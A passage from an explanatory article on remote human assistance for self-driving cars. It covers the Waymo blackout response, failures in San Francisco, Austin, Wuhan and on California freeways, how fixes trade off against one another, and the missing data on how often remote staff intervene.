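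The two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction to the cars, and cars that are blocking each other, as some were in San Francisco, can't leave however quickly the instruction arrives. The route also depends on the company having staff to spare. During the blackout, the same surge of questions from cars slowed responses on Waymo's emergency hotline, and city officials complained that one took almost an hour. To answer within 30 seconds in the next blackout, a company would probably need staff who only answer officials.

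A phone line wouldn't have helped much on Interstate 280 either, because the officers had only seconds. The rules had been in force for four months by then. When police direct traffic on the spot, the car itself has to understand them, and a regulator can require that ability but can't provide it. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the federal government is working on its own requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

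### Remedies that work against each other

The obvious remedy for each failure could make another more likely.

| What failed | Where | Possible remedy | What it could make worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval came too slowly | San Francisco | Let cars decide more by themselves | Mistakes that a worker would have caught |
| The human answer was wrong | Austin | Ask a second worker | Backlogs |
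| Many cars failed together, perhaps through a central system | Wuhan | Let each car pull over without central help | Cars that are harder to direct as a fleet |
| Cars did not recognise outside authority | California freeways | Stop and ask near cones and police | Blocked roads and more questions |

Waymo responded to the blackout by making its cars more decisive at dark signals. The same change would be dangerous near roadworks, where an uncertain car should hold back, so a single caution setting can't solve both problems. What a car should do while it waits for an answer depends on how much harm the delay could do. Behind a school bus, waiting takes a minute, and the car should stay put until it is sure. At a dark intersection in a citywide blackout, a stationary car may be blocking an ambulance, so it should cross using the well-known rule for intersections without a signal. A company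 can write defaults like these into the software in advance, much as Scerri's office assistants planned when to stop waiting for their users.

A handful of incidents can't show how often remote assistance fails. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, and the company reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. But blocking an ambulance without hitting it doesn't count as a crash, so the crash rate is a poor measure of the failures described here. To judge remote assistance, outsiders would need to know how often cars request help, how long they wait and how often the answer is wrong. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say.
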